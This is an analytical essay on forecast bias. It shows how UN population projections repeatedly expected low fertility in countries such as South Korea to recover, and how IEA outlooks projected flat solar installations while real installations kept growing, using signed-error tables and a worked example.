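# Why official forecasting bodies keep predicting trend reversals too early

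## What a premature forecast of a reversal looks like

A reversal forecast is premature if the trend continues past the date when it was forecast to flatten, peak or turn. The most important cases come from official forecasting bodies (the public and intergovernmental organisations whose forecasts governments use for planning), because some of these bodies have made this mistake in the same direction for many consecutive editions. Demographers kept forecasting that birth rates in low-birth countries would recover, energy analysts that solar installations would stop growing, and oil analysts that production was about to peak.

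### The forecasters and what they publish

The main body that forecasts population is the United Nations Population Division. The UN founded it in 1946, and it supplies the General Assembly and member governments with figures on births, deaths and migration. Its chief publication, *World Population Prospects*, now covers the years up to 2100. According to Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024), the 2024 edition was the 28th since 1951, and about a quarter of the indicators for the Sustainable Development Goals (targets that UN members set themselves for 2030) rely on its data. National governments use such figures to set budgets and to prepare for a younger or older population. The U.S. Census Bureau publishes its own figures for more than 200 countries and areas.

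The nearest counterpart in energy is the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose members are mostly wealthy countries. Its yearly *World Energy Outlook* covers the energy system, investment and emissions. *IEA* (Evans, 2026), an article in the climate publication Carbon Brief, ranks the outlook among the most influential annual works on where energy is heading.

Both organisations reissue their forecasts on a schedule, and each dated edition is called a vintage. (The UN calls it a "revision", so its 1990 vintage is the "1990 revision".) A single vintage can be wrong for all sorts of reasons, many of them bad luck, but comparing several vintages with what happened gives some idea of the forecaster's habits.

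Detecting a habit of missing in one direction requires keeping the sign of the error. The signed error is the forecast minus the outcome. If a ministry forecasts 80 and the outcome is 100, the signed error is −20, or −20% of the outcome. Many accuracy measures drop the sign because they are meant to show only the size of the misses. These measures give the same score to a forecaster who is always 20% too low and one who is 20% too low half the time and 20% too high the other half. A planner can correct the first forecaster's numbers by adding a quarter to each, but can do little to correct the second's.

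Much of what these bodies publish is called projection, meaning a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions, whether or not the body thinks them likely. Evans describes the three main projections in the IEA's 2026 *World Energy Outlook*. The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies already in law or in force. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet brought in. The net-zero scenario starts from the goal of limiting warming to 1.5C by 2100 and works backwards to what would have to happen, so it would not be a failed prediction if the world missed the goal.

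The distinction between a projection and a forecast is fair, but it doesn't help a planner much. A ministry deciding how many schools to build needs one number, and it will normally take the middle projection, whatever it is called. When planners treat a projection as the likely outcome, it seems reasonable to score it as a forecast. If its assumptions keep erring in the same direction, planners need to know that, even if the arithmetic was correct.

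### Three forms of the error

How the error looks depends on which way the trend was going and how sharply the forecaster bends it.

Forecasters sometimes predict a recovery in a series that keeps falling, as they have with fertility. The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age lasted through her life. The U.S. Census Bureau had assumed that South Korea's rate would stop falling and gradually rise, but it saw no sign of a rebound and dropped the assumption (*Census Bureau Releases Updated Population Estimates and Projections for 34 Countries*, 2024). The outcome keeps falling below the forecast, so the signed errors (forecast minus outcome) are positive.

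Solar power is an example of a growing flow (a quantity per year, here the solar panels installed worldwide) that forecasters expect to stay flat. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA raised its starting point every year to match the latest data, then projected roughly level annual installations from there. This is perhaps not strictly a reversal, since nothing goes down, but growth that had run at a high rate for years drops to zero in the first year or so of the forecast, which is a large break in the trend. The signed errors are negative, meaning the forecasts were too low.

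For oil, forecasters predicted that a rising series would peak and then decline. This is a more specific claim than a flat line, because it usually includes a peak year that anyone can check. It also produces larger errors when it is wrong, since the forecast and the outcome move in opposite directions. The signed errors are again negative.

Readers therefore need to know the direction of the trend to interpret the sign of a forecast error. Repeated positive errors on a falling series are the same mistake as repeated negative errors on a rising one.

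### An invented series

In a simplified, made-up example, a quantity starts at 100 and grows 25% a year. Each year a forecaster looks up the correct latest value and predicts no further growth.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 100 | 125 | 156 | 195 | 244 | 305 |
| Vintage of year 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Vintage of year 1 | | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
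| Vintage of year 2 | | | 156 | 156 | 156 | 156 |
| Vintage of year 3 | | | | 195 | 195 | 195 |

After three years the outcome is 195 and the year-0 forecast is still 100. The signed error is −95, or −49% of the outcome.

The year-1 forecaster has newer data and starts from a higher number, but three years later is also off by −49% (125 against 244), as is the year-2 forecaster. With steady growth at a rate *g*, the percentage error of a no-growth forecast *h* years ahead is 1/(1 + *g*)^*h* − 1, regardless of when the forecast was made. At 25% growth, the error is −20% after one year, −36% after two, −49% after three and −67% after five. In absolute units, the three-year error grows with each new forecast, from 95 to 119 to 149.

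This also explains how an organisation can repeat such a forecast for years without anyone inside it feeling foolish. Each vintage is right about the present. Each is also higher than the last, so the forecaster can truthfully claim to have revised upwards, and the one-year miss of 20% is small enough to attribute to an exceptional year.

On a chart of a rising series, the actual values form a line that climbs and steepens. Each forecast starts on that line and runs horizontally to the right, so the forecasts all end up below the actual values. When a series is falling and the forecasts predict a recovery, they all end up above it. Forecasts without this tendency would scatter, some above the outcome and some below. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra drew the best-known chart of this type, using the IEA's solar forecasts, and Koomey calls it iconic.

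The picture can mislead because neighbouring vintages cover many of the same years. A single surprise, such as a boom that nobody could have foreseen, can put three or four vintages on the wrong side together. A statistical test therefore can't treat four lines below the curve as four independent failures.

### Why a chart of the total hides the error

The shelves, or flat stretches in the forecasts, are visible only if the chart shows the flow, such as the solar capacity the world adds each year. Charts very often show the total capacity standing instead. That total keeps rising as long as more capacity is added than wears out, so it can grow even when annual installations are flat.

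The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) put solar additions in 2025 at just over 600 gigawatts and total capacity at about 2,800 gigawatts. If additions stayed at 600 gigawatts a year and no panels wore out, the total would double to about 5,800 gigawatts by the end of 2030. A reader who saw only the total would probably take this for a bullish forecast, even though it assumes that annual additions have stopped growing.

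The invented series shows the same result in numbers. Suppose the flow has long grown at 25% a year and reaches 100 in year 0. The total at that point is 100 + 80 + 64 and so on, which adds up to 500. Three years later the true total is 977, but a forecaster who held the flow at 100 would have predicted 800. The forecast is then 49% too low for the flow but only 18% too low for the total, because most of the total already existed in year 0 and didn't have to be forecast. The forecast total also still rises by 60%. On a chart it is a straight line while the true total curves upward, a difference that is hard to judge by eye over a few years.

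Adding up across places or age groups can also hide errors. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) shows that most of the UN's past projections of world population came within 1% or 2% of later estimates, but part of that accuracy came from regional errors that cancelled out. In Europe, the UN often projected too many children because it overestimated birth rates, and too few old people because it underestimated life expectancy. A premature reversal is therefore easier to find in the quantity the forecaster had to assume, here the birth rate, than in the total.

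### The opposite error

Forecasters, even serious ones with good data, also miss turns that do come. When they extend a rising line and the series flattens, the signed error is positive. The U.S. Census Bureau projected a faster fall in fertility than Côte d'Ivoire had, and had to revise the rate upwards in the same release that lowered South Korea's. *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (pv magazine, 2026) reports that the trade association SolarPower Europe cut its forecast of total solar capacity in 2030 from 7.1 to 6.6 terawatts (thousands of gigawatts). A forecaster who responded to past errors by tilting every forecast upwards would only replace one bias with the other.

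The same mistake can cause both errors. Around 2014 the UN put the chance that world population would stop growing this century at about 30%. UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the chance of a peak within the century at 80%, and gave as one reason lower-than-expected fertility in some of the largest countries, particularly China. If a demographer expects birth rates to hold up or recover and they don't, the fertility forecast has predicted a reversal too early. That mistake also makes the population peak look later or less likely than it is.

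It can also be hard to tell at the time whether a turn has come. SolarPower Europe expects the world to install about 612 gigawatts of solar in 2026, 8% less than the 664 it counted for 2025, mainly because of policy changes in China. It calls this the first contraction in over 20 years and warns against reading it as a structural slowdown. The consultancy GlobalData, in Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026), also forecasts a fall, with a recovery from 2027, but it dates the previous fall to 2018, a year in which SolarPower Europe counts no contraction.

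### When the turn finally comes

Few things grow at 25% a year forever, so a forecaster who predicts the end of growth in every new forecast will eventually be right. That would not show that the earlier forecasts were basically sound and only a little early.

If the invented series stops growing in year 6, at 381, the forecast made that year is exactly right. The six earlier forecasts are still too low. The year-0 forecast of 100, for example, is 74% below the level at which the series settles. A forecast that predicts a turn too early can eventually be right about the direction but remain wrong about the level, which is usually what someone had to build for.

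Predicting a peak too early does not always produce a large error. Carbon Brief's headline on the 2023 *World Energy Outlook* said global carbon dioxide emissions could peak that year. Evans reports that, in the 2026 edition, the IEA thinks they might have peaked in 2025. If so, the first date was about two years early, but emissions were changing slowly. The same two-year error on a series growing 25% a year would have made the forecast 36% too low.

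How much a premature forecast of a reversal harms planners depends on how long they need to prepare. Suppose a grid company needs three years to build a connection and sizes its work by the latest version of the invented forecast. In year 3 it has capacity for 100 and needs 195. In year 4 it has 125 and needs 244. Even if it updates its plans with every new forecast, it never has much more than half of what it needs while growth lasts, and it catches up only in year 9, three years after growth has stopped. Real grids are short of room for solar now. According to pv magazine, SolarPower Europe lists grid congestion, too little storage and slow permits among the obstacles to further solar growth. It is unclear how much of this is due to low forecasts, since grids run late for many other reasons.

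Predicting a recovery in birth rates too early reduces a government's chance to act. A government that expects a recovery has less reason to pay for policies to raise the birth rate, or to prepare its schools and pensions for births staying low. UN DESA projects that by the late 2030s, half of the women in countries whose populations have already peaked will be too old to have children naturally. After that, even a policy that leads each woman to have more children will add fewer people than it would have ten years earlier.

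## Fertility: forecasts of recovery in low-birth countries

To project a population, demographers start with the number of people at each age, add births and immigrants, subtract deaths and emigrants, and repeat the calculation for each later period. The arithmetic is simple, but the rates it depends on are hard to predict. In countries with few births, the main difficulty has been the total fertility rate. The UN Population Division forecast a recovery in that rate in successive editions of its projections, but in East Asia the rate mostly kept falling.

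### How the UN projects a birth rate

*Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (Raftery, Alkema and Gerland, 2014) describes the fertility model that the UN adopted for its 2010 revision, which divides a country's history into three phases.

Phase I is the long period of high birth rates before the modern decline. Every country has left it, so the model omits it. Phase II is the decline itself, which starts slowly, runs fastest about halfway down and then slows. It ends some time after the rate falls below replacement level, the roughly 2.1 children per woman at which a population replaces itself without migration. Each country has at most a dozen five-year data points for this curve, so the model uses other countries' data to fill in the rest.

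Phase III is what comes after. A country enters it once its rate has risen in two consecutive five-year periods while below 2. From then on its forecast follows this equation:

*f*(next period) − *μ* = *ρ* × (*f*(this period) − *μ*) + a random error

Here *f* is the total fertility rate, *μ* is a long-run level, and *ρ* is the share of the gap between *f* and *μ* that remains after each period. Statisticians call this mean reversion.

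Suppose a country's fertility rate is 1.2, the long-run level is 1.75, and the gap between them shrinks by 10% each year. The gap starts at 0.55 and falls to 0.495 after one year, so the rate rises to about 1.26. After ten years, 35% of the gap remains, or 0.19, and the rate has reached 1.56.

The UN's model closed the gap much more slowly. Raftery and colleagues estimated that 89% of the gap remains after each five-year period, which is nearly 98% a year. At that pace, the same country reaches only 1.31 after ten years, and half of the gap remains after almost thirty. The table compares the central forecasts, leaving out the random error, for a country that starts at 1.2. Its first row shows the simpler rule that the UN used in its 2008 revision.

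| Rule | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.05 every five years, up to 1.85 | 1.30 | 1.45 | 1.70 |
| Long-run level 2.1, 89% of the gap survives each five years | 1.39 | 1.60 | 1.82 |
| Long-run level 1.75, 89% survives each five years | 1.31 | 1.44 | 1.58 |
| Long-run level 1.75, 90% survives each year | 1.56 | 1.71 | 1.75 |

The equation has no term for the recent trend, so a Phase III country at 1.2 gets the same central forecast whether it has just fallen or risen to that level. Because the forecast rise is a share of the gap to the long-run level, a country that starts lower is forecast to recover faster. With a long-run level of 2.1, a country at 1.2 should gain about 0.10 in the next five years and a country at 0.8 about 0.14. If fertility turns out lower than forecast, the next forecast therefore starts lower and rises faster.

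### Where the long-run level came from

For a long time the UN's analysts simply chose the level that fertility would reach in the long run. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects* (2003), which contains the 2002 revision, projects fertility of exactly 1.85 children per woman in South Korea, Singapore, Spain, Russia and Sweden in 2045–2050. Russia started from 1.14 and Sweden from 1.64. Thailand was projected to fall from 1.93 to the same level.

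The 2010 revision replaced this with the statistical model, and the long-run level rose to 2.1. The increase owed little to the data, because Raftery and colleagues estimated the *pace* of recovery from 54 five-year periods but fixed the long-run level in advance at replacement. The UN disclosed this assumption in the heading of its press release *World Population to reach 10 billion by 2100* (2011), which included the proviso that fertility in all countries converges to replacement. The 2010 revision was also the first standard edition to run to 2100 for every country instead of stopping at 2050, which gave the assumed level far more time to affect the totals.

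In 2012, Basten, Coleman and Gu objected that the UN had no justification for forecasting a recovery in fertility in South Korea, Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan. Their own statistical agencies projected lower rates than the UN did, surveys there gave no sign that people wanted more children, and the UN's evidence came mostly from Europe. Raftery and colleagues did not fully accept the criticism, but they proposed a version of the model that could accommodate it. Each country would get its own long-run fertility level, drawn from a worldwide distribution whose average could not exceed 2.1. When they fitted this version, Singapore's long-run level fell from 2.1 to 1.5, while the projections for most of the other countries barely changed.

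The remaining countries had no past recovery on which to base a forecast. *Probabilistic Projection of Subnational Total Fertility Rates* (2017), which reviews the national model, explains that the model uses the world averages for the level and the pace when a country has not yet experienced Phase III.

The way countries got into the sample seems to me a more serious weakness than the choice between 1.85 and 2.1.

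By 2010, 21 countries had entered Phase III (19 in Europe, plus the United States and Singapore). Each qualified because its fertility had risen twice in a row. Countries where fertility kept falling never qualified, so they contributed nothing to the estimate. Such a sample can show how fast fertility recovers once a recovery starts, but it provides very little evidence about how likely a recovery is.

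The UN has since lowered its forecasts. In its 2024 revision, it projects that fertility in countries whose populations have already peaked will recover to an average of only 1.4 births per woman by 2100.

### Forecasts and outcomes in South Korea, China and Japan

The 2002 revision put South Korea's fertility rate at 1.41 for 2000–2005, 1.38 for 2010–2015, 1.52 for 2020–2025 and 1.85 for 2045–2050. The actual rate was below 0.9 in every year from 2020 to 2025, so the forecast for that period was too high by at least 0.62, more than two thirds of the actual rate.

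The predicted recovery explains only a small part of that error, because a no-change forecast of 1.41 would also have been more than 0.5 too high. Over twenty years, the larger mistake was a central forecast that did not allow for a further steep fall.

Later UN revisions started from lower fertility rates and again projected a rise. The blog Do the Math plots the revisions from 2010 to 2022 against the rates later recorded. South Korea's rate fell from 1.22 in 2010 to 0.91 in 2019, while the 2010, 2012, 2015 and 2017 revisions all projected an increase. The 2019 revision was the first to project a slight further decline before the increase, and the 2022 revision still projected the upturn too early. According to Our World in Data's *South Korea's population is set to shrink* (2026), the 2024 revision projects a rise from about 0.7 to 1 by the middle of the century and 1.3 by 2100. In 22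 years, the UN's projection for Korea around 2050 has fallen from 1.85 to 1.

The UN's forecast for China is easier to excuse. The UN expected a slow recovery there too, and from the mid-1990s until 2017 the data closely resembled one. The fertility rate then fell to 1.50 by 2019 and continued towards 1.0. The fall came after the government had relaxed and then abolished the one-child policy, when a forecaster might reasonably have expected more births.

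Do the Math chose most of its countries because their rates had fallen furthest, which guarantees that forecasts will look too high. A fairer test would include all countries, regardless of how their fertility changed. Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*. They re-estimated the UN's model using only the data up to 1995, 2000 and 2006, forecast fifteen years ahead from each date, and scored the results for 144 countries and territories. These reconstructed forecasts differ from those the UN published at the time, but they show how the model performs without its users' later adjustments.

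Where the rate started below 1.5, the model's forecasts were too high by an average of 0.08 children per woman, and by 0.12 in the last five years, which are modest errors compared with Korea's. Outcomes fell below the model's 80% range more often in countries that started between 1.5 and 2.1, nearly 20% of the time instead of the expected 10% or so. Observed rates tended to rise if they started below about 1.5 and fall if they started above it. The UN's model put the dividing line at 1.66, so it forecast small recoveries for countries between those two levels, whose rates kept falling.

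The UN's model, run from 2006, projected a lasting recovery in Japan's fertility rate. The rate did rise after 2006, but by less than projected, and by 2021 it had fallen back close to its starting level.

### National forecasters

East Asia's own statistical agencies forecast lower fertility rates than the UN, but they also kept predicting recoveries. Japan's National Institute of Population and Social Security Research lowered its long-run forecast from 1.80 in 1992 to 1.61, then 1.39, then 1.26 in 2006. When births picked up a little, it raised the forecast to 1.35 in 2012 and 1.44 in 2017, then cut it to 1.36 in 2023. The actual rate in 2024 was 1.15. The closest of the seven forecasts was the 1.26 from 2006, made when births were near a low.

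Statistics Korea, the national statistical agency, repeatedly projected that South Korea's fertility rate would bottom out in two or three years. In the middle scenario of its 2019 projection, the rate fell to 0.86 children per woman in 2021, then rose to 1.27 by 2040. The 2021 edition put the low at 0.70 in 2024, and the 2023 edition put it at 0.65 in 2025, with a recovery to 1.08 by 2072. The 2021 edition was close, since the rate bottomed out at 0.72 in 2023.

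In the United States, the argument over fertility forecasts is about the finances of Social Security, the public pension system. Its Trustees must look 75 years ahead, and a higher fertility assumption makes the finances look better because more births now mean more workers paying in later. The Trustees assumed a long-run rate of 2.0 children per woman until 2023, when one of the outside technical panels that review their methods every few years advised a lower figure. They lowered the rate to 1.9 in 2024, and their 2025 report assumes it will reach that level only in 2050. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget forecasts for Congress, used 1.6 in its January 2025 projections.

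The American fertility rate was already about 1.6, so the budget office was forecasting little change, while the Trustees were forecasting a rise of almost a fifth. The UN had also predicted a rise. *Do the Math* shows the American rate falling from 1.93 in 2010 to 1.69 in 2019, while successive UN projections turned upwards.

### Why demographers expected a recovery

The best reason to expect a recovery was a flaw in the total fertility rate, which drops when women have children later, even if they end up having just as many. Suppose women in some country have 1.5 children on average, but the average age at birth rises by a tenth of a year every year. About a tenth of the births that would have happened in any one year are postponed, and the measured rate is 1.35. When the average age stops rising, the rate returns to 1.5 without anyone having decided on a larger family.

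During the 1990s the fertility rate fell below 1.3 in much of southern, central and eastern Europe, and in the following decade it rose in most of those countries. Ciganda and colleagues attribute much of the rise to a slowdown in the postponement of births. The demographers who forecast recoveries were therefore extrapolating from a rise they had already observed. Raftery and colleagues called the recovery well documented and cited a 2009 article by Myrskylä, Kohler and Billari on how advances in development reverse fertility declines. Mikko Myrskylä also co-authored the 2026 test that found most of the recoveries had not lasted.

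In that later count, 55 countries and territories had fallen below 1.5 births per woman by 2006. In 40 of them the rate later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but 32 of those 40 have since dropped back below 1.5. More than half of the 55 are now at or below the lowest level they had reached by 2006. Several of the recoveries peaked in 2015 or 2021, just as the fifteen-year test periods from 2000 and 2006 ended, so even the backtest overstates how well the expectation of recovery has held up.

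None of this refutes the argument that the fertility rate will make a one-time gain when women stop postponing births further. But that argument gives no reason to expect the rate to keep climbing towards 1.85 or 2.1, and the number of children women eventually have could also fall.

The second reason for expecting a recovery was that governments that paid for childcare and parental leave would make it easier for people to have the children they wanted. Finland has had generous family support for decades, but its fertility rate still fell from 1.86 in 2010 to 1.36 in 2019 and 1.32 in 2022. Successive UN forecasts kept predicting a rise there too. Births might have fallen further without the support, but Finland's experience shows that good family policy is a poor basis for forecasting a recovery.

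In some countries that had already rebounded, including Romania, Germany and Slovenia, fertility rose substantially, and the UN's model tracked these rises better than competing models did. But East Asia did not follow the European pattern. In 2006 the four places with fertility rates below 1.2 were Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea. The UN's model forecast a rise in all four, but fertility fell in all of them. People there were marrying later or not at all, and unlike in much of Europe, too few children were born outside marriage to make up for it.

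The two new models that Ciganda and colleagues built for comparison made the same mistake in those four places, although neither uses an assumed long-run level. Both were fitted to past data, which was then largely European, so removing the fixed target would not have been enough to foresee what happened in Korea.

### South Korea since 2023

South Korea's fertility rate then rose from a low of 0.72 in 2023 to about 0.8 in 2025. Statistics Korea's middle projection for 2025 was 0.65, and the actual rate exceeded even the agency's optimistic projection.

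Korea's fertility rate has continued to rise. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) puts the rate for the third quarter of 2026 at 0.90, up 0.09 from a year earlier. Births in the first nine months reached 218,896, up 14.3% from a year earlier and the fastest growth for that period since records began in 1981. If the rise continues in the fourth quarter, the annual rate will reach 0.9 for the first time since 2019.

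South Korea's statistics ministry attributes the rise in births to more marriages, a larger population in their thirties, and warmer attitudes to having children. A larger population in their thirties can explain a rise in the number of births, but the total fertility rate largely corrects for how many women there are at each age. In September, births rose by 12.2%, and the fertility rate rose by 0.10 to 0.95, or about 12%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026). So nearly all of that month's increase came from women having children at a higher rate.

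It is less clear how long this can last. Marriages tend to lead births in Korea, and they fell by 11.7% in September. They also fell over the third quarter, for the first time in 11 quarters, according to 星島日報's *南韓出生人數增幅創紀錄 生育率8年來首回0.9* (2026). The ministry attributes the fall to the timing of the Chuseok holiday and to a newly announced payment for couples that starts next year, which gives them a reason to delay registering. If that is right, the delayed marriages should be registered in early 2027. If they aren't, births will probably slow a year or two later.

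The rebound does little to vindicate the older forecasts. Linear interpolation between the 2002 revision's published points implies a rate of about 1.59 for 2025–2030, and Korea's rate would have to rise about 75% from 0.9 to reach it. Even an annual rate of 0.9 would be below the 0.92 of 2019 and far below the 1.22 of 2010, when the UN was already forecasting a recovery. Whatever happens next, schools and pension funds that planned on those forecasts have had to deal with two decades of fewer children than expected.

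The UN's 2024 revision appears to be too low for South Korea, after a long run of revisions that were too high. It projects that the fertility rate will rise from 0.7 to 1 by mid-century, which implies about 0.73 for 2026 if the rise is roughly steady. That would be about 0.17 too low. Anyone who had lowered the Korean forecast further to correct for the UN's record would have done worse.

### Where the UN expected decline too soon

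In countries with high fertility, forecasts have tended to be too low rather than too high. Ciganda and colleagues found that where the rate started at 2.1 or above, the UN's model was 0.09 too low on average and their own models were 0.11 too low. All the models forecast a faster decline than occurred, and a country's past rates give little warning that its decline is about to stall. In Kazakhstan the rate was already rising in 2006 and kept rising, but the UN's model forecast a fall.

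Older UN revisions contain similar errors. The 2002 revision projected that Pakistan would have 3.14 children per woman in 2020–2025, down from 5.08 twenty years earlier, but recent estimates are around 3.5. The UN expected low fertility to spread quickly at the time. PRB (2003), a summary by the Population Reference Bureau, reports that the same revision projected below-replacement fertility in three quarters of all countries in the less developed regions by 2050.

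These errors changed the projected world population. The 2002 revision cut the projection for 2050 from 9.3 to 8.9 billion, with about half of the cut due to fewer expected births. The 2010 revision returned to 9.3 billion, using a new model in which African birth rates declined more slowly than the UN had previously expected. The 2012 revision raised the projection to 9.6 billion. The United Nations (2013) listed adjusted fertility levels first among the reasons for its higher long-run total.

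Fertility fell faster than the UN forecast in some high-birth countries. Timor-Leste's rate fell from 4.85 to 3.34 between 2010 and 2019, much faster than forecast, probably because the UN was using old and incomplete data. India's rate also fell faster than successive UN forecasts had projected. On average, though, both high and low rates moved towards the middle of the range more slowly than the UN's model projected, so its bias is hard to describe as simply expecting too many births.

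### Whether the current projections are still too high

The UN's 2024 revision projects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than the UN anticipated in June 2013, according to Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024). The Global Burden of Disease project, a health research programme based in Seattle, goes further, projecting a world fertility rate of 1.59 in 2100, against about 1.8 in the UN's projection. It links births to girls' schooling, access to contraception, child mortality and population density, so its projection depends on forecasts of all four. Critics of the project's earlier projections questioned both those assumptions and the quality of the underlying data. The Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna, which relies on panels of demographers, projects a rate between the two, at about 1.7.

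Ciganda and colleagues compare forecasts for 2038, which is near enough to be useful for planning. They cover 130 countries and territories, 44 of which had fertility rates below 1.5 in 2023.

| Forecast for 2038 | Below 1.5 | Below 1.3 | Average rate, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual in 2023 | 44 | 19 | 1.98 |
| UN, 2024 revision | 42 | 11 | 1.81 |
| Ciganda and colleagues | 58 | 12 | 1.76 |
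| Global Burden of Disease | 57 | 24 | 1.66 |

The UN expects very low fertility to become slightly less common over fifteen years, even as the world average falls. Nine of the 44 countries rise back above 1.5 births per woman in its projection, while none do in the model Ciganda and colleagues prefer. The UN projection looks like a milder form of the old assumption that fertility will recover. The evidence for continued decline is strongest for countries now just above 1.5, because many countries have passed through that range and most kept declining.

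The UN and Ciganda and colleagues roughly agree that fertility will recover modestly in the countries with the lowest rates, such as South Korea. Ciganda and colleagues consider this the least certain part of their forecast and think it is more likely to be too high than too low, given how many past recoveries faded. Korea's figures since 2023 are evidence against that view, but they cover only one country and three years.

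The UN used to revise its population projections every two years. In September 2026 the UN Population Division was still presenting the 2024 edition as its flagship report, so governments were planning from projections published in the month Korean births began to rise.

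## Solar power: forecasts that annual installations would stop growing

Solar power grew so fast that one IEA projection was out by a factor of four within five years, whereas a forecast of recovery in slow-moving birth rates can take a decade to look badly wrong. The world first installed 1 gigawatt (GW) of solar in a single year in 2004, 10 GW in 2010 and 100 GW in 2019, according to DNV's *Energy Transition Outlook* (2022). The IEA's latest count for 2025 is 634 GW. Through most of that growth, the main scenario in the agency's *World Energy Outlook* had annual installations staying roughly flat.

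### The Outlook's projections and the outcomes

In 2000, the IEA expected the world's total solar capacity to reach 18 GW by 2020, according to Energy Bulletin. The 2010 edition of its forecast was higher, and Voronoi's *Global Solar PV Capacity Was 12× a 2010 IEA Projection for 2025* (2026) compares it with capacity figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). The table adds some later editions.

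| Edition and scenario | Projection | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18 GW in total by 2020 | 710 GW | −97% |
| 2010, New Policies | 57 GW in total by 2015 | 222 GW | −74% |
| 2010, New Policies | 110 GW in total by 2020 | 710 GW | −85% |
| 2010, New Policies | 197 GW in total by 2025 | 2,383 GW | −92% |
| 2017 and 2018, New Policies | About 100 GW a year to 2040 | 634 GW in 2025 | −84% |
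| 2022, Stated Policies | 3,020 GW in total by 2030 | 2,383 GW by 2025 | Not yet known |

The totals forecast in 2010 imply installations of about 11 GW a year in 2016–2020 and 17 GW a year in 2021–2025. The world installed 10 GW in 2010, so the first figure implies almost no change. Actual installations averaged 98 and 335 GW a year.

The 2022 edition's forecast is much closer, but it will probably be too low as well. For its 2030 total to be correct, annual installations would have to fall to about 127 GW, a quarter of the 510 GW that IRENA counts for 2025.

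Extending the trend would also have produced a wrong forecast. Annual installations grew tenfold in the six years to 2010, or about 47% a year, and at that pace they would have reached about 316 GW in 2019 instead of 100 GW. An analyst in 2010 had good reason to expect slower growth, but the IEA forecast almost none. Growth slowed to about 29% a year over the next nine years.

Like the IEA, the research company BloombergNEF (BNEF) underestimated solar growth. In 2020 it projected that the world would have 1,534 GW of solar capacity by 2025, about a third less than IRENA later counted.

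### Outside checks on the Outlook

Auke Hoekstra, a research engineer at Eindhoven University of Technology, drew the well-known chart of these projections. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* (2017), he plotted data from the Outlooks of 13 of the previous 16 years against actual installations. He updated the chart the following year, and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) quotes him as asking, "Do these guys ever learn?"

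In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the American energy researcher Jonathan Koomey checked a critic's chart by having a colleague replot the 2017 and 2018 editions of the IEA's World Energy Outlook with all three scenarios. The Current Policies Scenario assumed that support schemes would end on their expiry dates, the New Policies Scenario that governments would renew them, and the Sustainable Development Scenario that governments would adopt stronger ones. Renewing the policies almost doubled annual installations by 2040 in the 2017 edition and added about 50% in the 2018 edition. In both editions, the stronger policies roughly doubled installations again. Koomey concluded that the IEA treated policy as the main driver of solar growth, and perhaps the only one.

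He thought this was inconsistent with how panels get cheaper. Historically, their cost has fallen by 20–25% each time cumulative production doubles. The world had 386 GW of solar at the end of 2017, so another twenty years at 100 GW a year would bring the total to nearly 2,400 GW, about 2.6 doublings. Panels would then cost roughly half as much, yet in the IEA's main scenario annual installations would still not grow. That is possible, because solar power loses value as more of it is generated at midday, but the assumption needs to be justified.

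The most thorough review is *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?*, a peer-reviewed study from LUT University in Finland published in *Renewable and Sustainable Energy Reviews*. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer summarise it in pv magazine. The study covers every Outlook from 1993 to 2022, including both the business-as-usual scenarios and those that start from a climate or sustainability goal. It finds that the IEA projected total energy demand fairly accurately but badly underestimated renewable electricity, especially solar, which rules out a general tendency to underestimate everything.

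Even the 2022 net-zero scenario has annual solar installations peaking at 657 GW in 2040. The LUT researchers put actual installations in 2024 at 593 GW.

These critics of the IEA have a stake in the argument, since they publish pathways to an energy system that runs entirely on renewables. Their 2017 pathway had 3,513 GW of solar by 2025. IRENA counts 2,383 GW, and the highest estimates are about 3,000 GW. The pathway described what an all-renewable system would need and didn't predict what the world would build, but the IEA scenario they criticise isn't a prediction either.

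### The five-year market forecasts

The IEA has long replied that its Outlook scenarios are not forecasts. But its yearly report on the renewables market, which looks only five or six years ahead, is a forecast. The IEA's announcement *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV* (2025) calls that year's edition the "latest medium-term forecast".

These reports cover all renewables, though wind and solar supply most of the growth. *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?* (Evans, 2016) compares the 2013 to 2016 editions and finds the same pattern as in the Outlook, with forecast additions falling in the first year and then staying level at the lower rate. After a record 153 GW was added in 2015, the 2016 edition forecast 148 GW for 2016, 134 GW for 2017 and 131 GW for 2018. Additions did not fall in any of those three years. They set a record every year for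 23 years up to 2025, according to later IEA figures reported in *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (pv magazine, 2026).

The IEA had presented the 2016 edition as a significant increase, and it did raise its five-year forecast by 13%. It also published an "accelerated case" 29% above the main forecast, which assumed that governments would fix problems with grids, policy and finance. So the IEA knew that growth might continue, but it treated this as a special case.

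In July 2020 pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) judged that the agency had at last begun to take solar seriously. The biggest revisions were still to come. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years*, followed the forecast for one fixed period, 2022 to 2026, through three editions:

| Edition | Renewable capacity to be added in 2022–2026 | Change from 2020 edition |
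|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,092 GW | |
| 2021 | 1,496 GW | +37% |
| 2022 | 1,920 GW | +76% |

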